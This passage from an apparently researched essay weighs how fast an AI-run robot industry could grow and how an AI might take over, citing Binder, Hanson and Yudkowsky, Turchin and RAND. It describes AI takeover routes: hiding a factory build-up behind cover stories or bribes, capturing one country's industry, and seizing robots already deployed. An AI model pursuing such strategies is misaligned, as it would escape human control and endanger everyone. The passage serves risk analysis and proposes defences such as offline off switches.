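Robots are still a long way from running such an economy. Binder, writing in August 2026, reports that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He thinks the machinery is good enough, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, and people have used remote-controlled arms to perform surgery and handle radioactive material. He argues that robots mainly lack a competent mind to control them, and that current AI is not close to doing everything people can do.

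Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and installed 542,000 that year. Most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, about five times as long as Binder's automated economy would need.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. In May 2025, Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 had ever been made. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, and Binder still described production as near zero in August 2026. Prices have fallen faster than output has grown. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

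Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Output would have to double about every seven months for five years to grow from 13,000 to even the lower figure. This is conceivable because carmakers could convert existing plants, but there would first have to be demand for millions of robots, which depends on the AI.

### Twelve years or a hundred days

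To grow a thousandfold, an industry has to double ten times, since 2^10 is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Drexler's desktop factory, if power and materials kept up | 10 hours |
| 10 days | Binder's fastest advanced solar power | 100 days |
| 1.2 years | Binder's automated economy with present methods | 12 years |
| 1.2 years at first, then 79% as long each time | The same, with Forethought's middle guess about learning | 5 years |
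| 2 years | An automated economy without fossil fuels | 20 years |
| 6 years | The most recent doubling of the world's robots | 60 years |

The world economy could not grow a thousandfold on Earth without extraordinary changes. It uses about 18 trillion watts of power, and a thousand times that would be about 9% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Such growth is easier to imagine for an industry that starts small, such as one company's robot factories.

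If other countries notice an AI's industry when it is 1% the size of their own, and their own does not grow, the AI's industry needs between six and seven more doublings to catch up. If each doubling takes 1.2 years, the other countries have about eight years to respond. If each takes ten days, they have 66 days, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty or build a factory.

If the other countries' industry grew just as fast, however, the AI's would stay at 1%. A secret factory staffed by ordinary robots is therefore a poor plan when everyone else has robots too. Molecular machines would pose a danger that robots do not, because a small stock of them could outgrow an entire economy that lacked them. An AI limited to ordinary robots would do better to gain control of the ones other people were building.

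### A build-up in plain sight

In "Whither Manufacturing?", a December 2008 post included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that advanced manufacturing need not shrink to the size of a home appliance. Large plants are often cheaper per unit of capacity, because capacity rises with a plant's volume while cost rises roughly with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the capacity costs only about four times as much. Hanson told Yudkowsky that the less local manufacturing was, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed without anyone noticing.

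Yudkowsky answered that an AI with good social skills could invent excuses or pay bribes to cover nearly anything, and that it might need only a few proteins ordered by post. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence, since those proteins would have to grow into a small industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world". By then they were discussing different kinds of factory. A cover story can hide the purpose of a parcel, but a steel mill is harder to hide because satellites, neighbours and the company that supplies its electricity can all detect it.

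A cover story for a steel mill only has to hide who will control its products, though, and people may not ask. Binder expects heavy investment in robot factories once they can run without workers, because they will be so profitable. He doubts that any ban on them could hold everywhere for long. If one state banned them, they would open in a neighboring one. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If production doubled every year, a two-year lead would give a country four times its rival's output.

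The long warning that a slow build-up provides may be less useful than it appears. In the 1960s, a country's rivals could see that it was building missiles, and they knew what missiles were for. Robot factories, like the automation Cotra expects, would look like ordinary business, and counting them would reveal nothing about the aims of the AI running them.

In Turchin's slower route to extinction, which makes use of this, an AI captures one country, builds robots to replace the workers there, and then attacks everyone else. Other governments could count the factories by satellite, but the country would have an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, and its neighbours might hesitate to start a war over what looked like industrial policy. They would have the best chance to act in the second step, while the country still depended on imported chips and machine tools.

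People inside the country would lose influence during the same period. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, and Binder fears that full automation could make every state resemble an oil-rich one whose rulers can ignore the population. Technicians who could once have stopped an AI by striking would no longer run anything it needed.

RAND's team counted control of physical systems among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. An AI could gain such control without building anything by taking over robots that companies and armies had already deployed. The time left for defence would then depend on how quickly people could disconnect the robots, rather than on the doubling time of the factories that made them. One AI would find it harder to take over all the robots at once if they had separate owners, different software and an off switch that works without a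 network. These precautions would also make the robots more expensive to run, which gives each owner a reason to leave the precautions to someone else.
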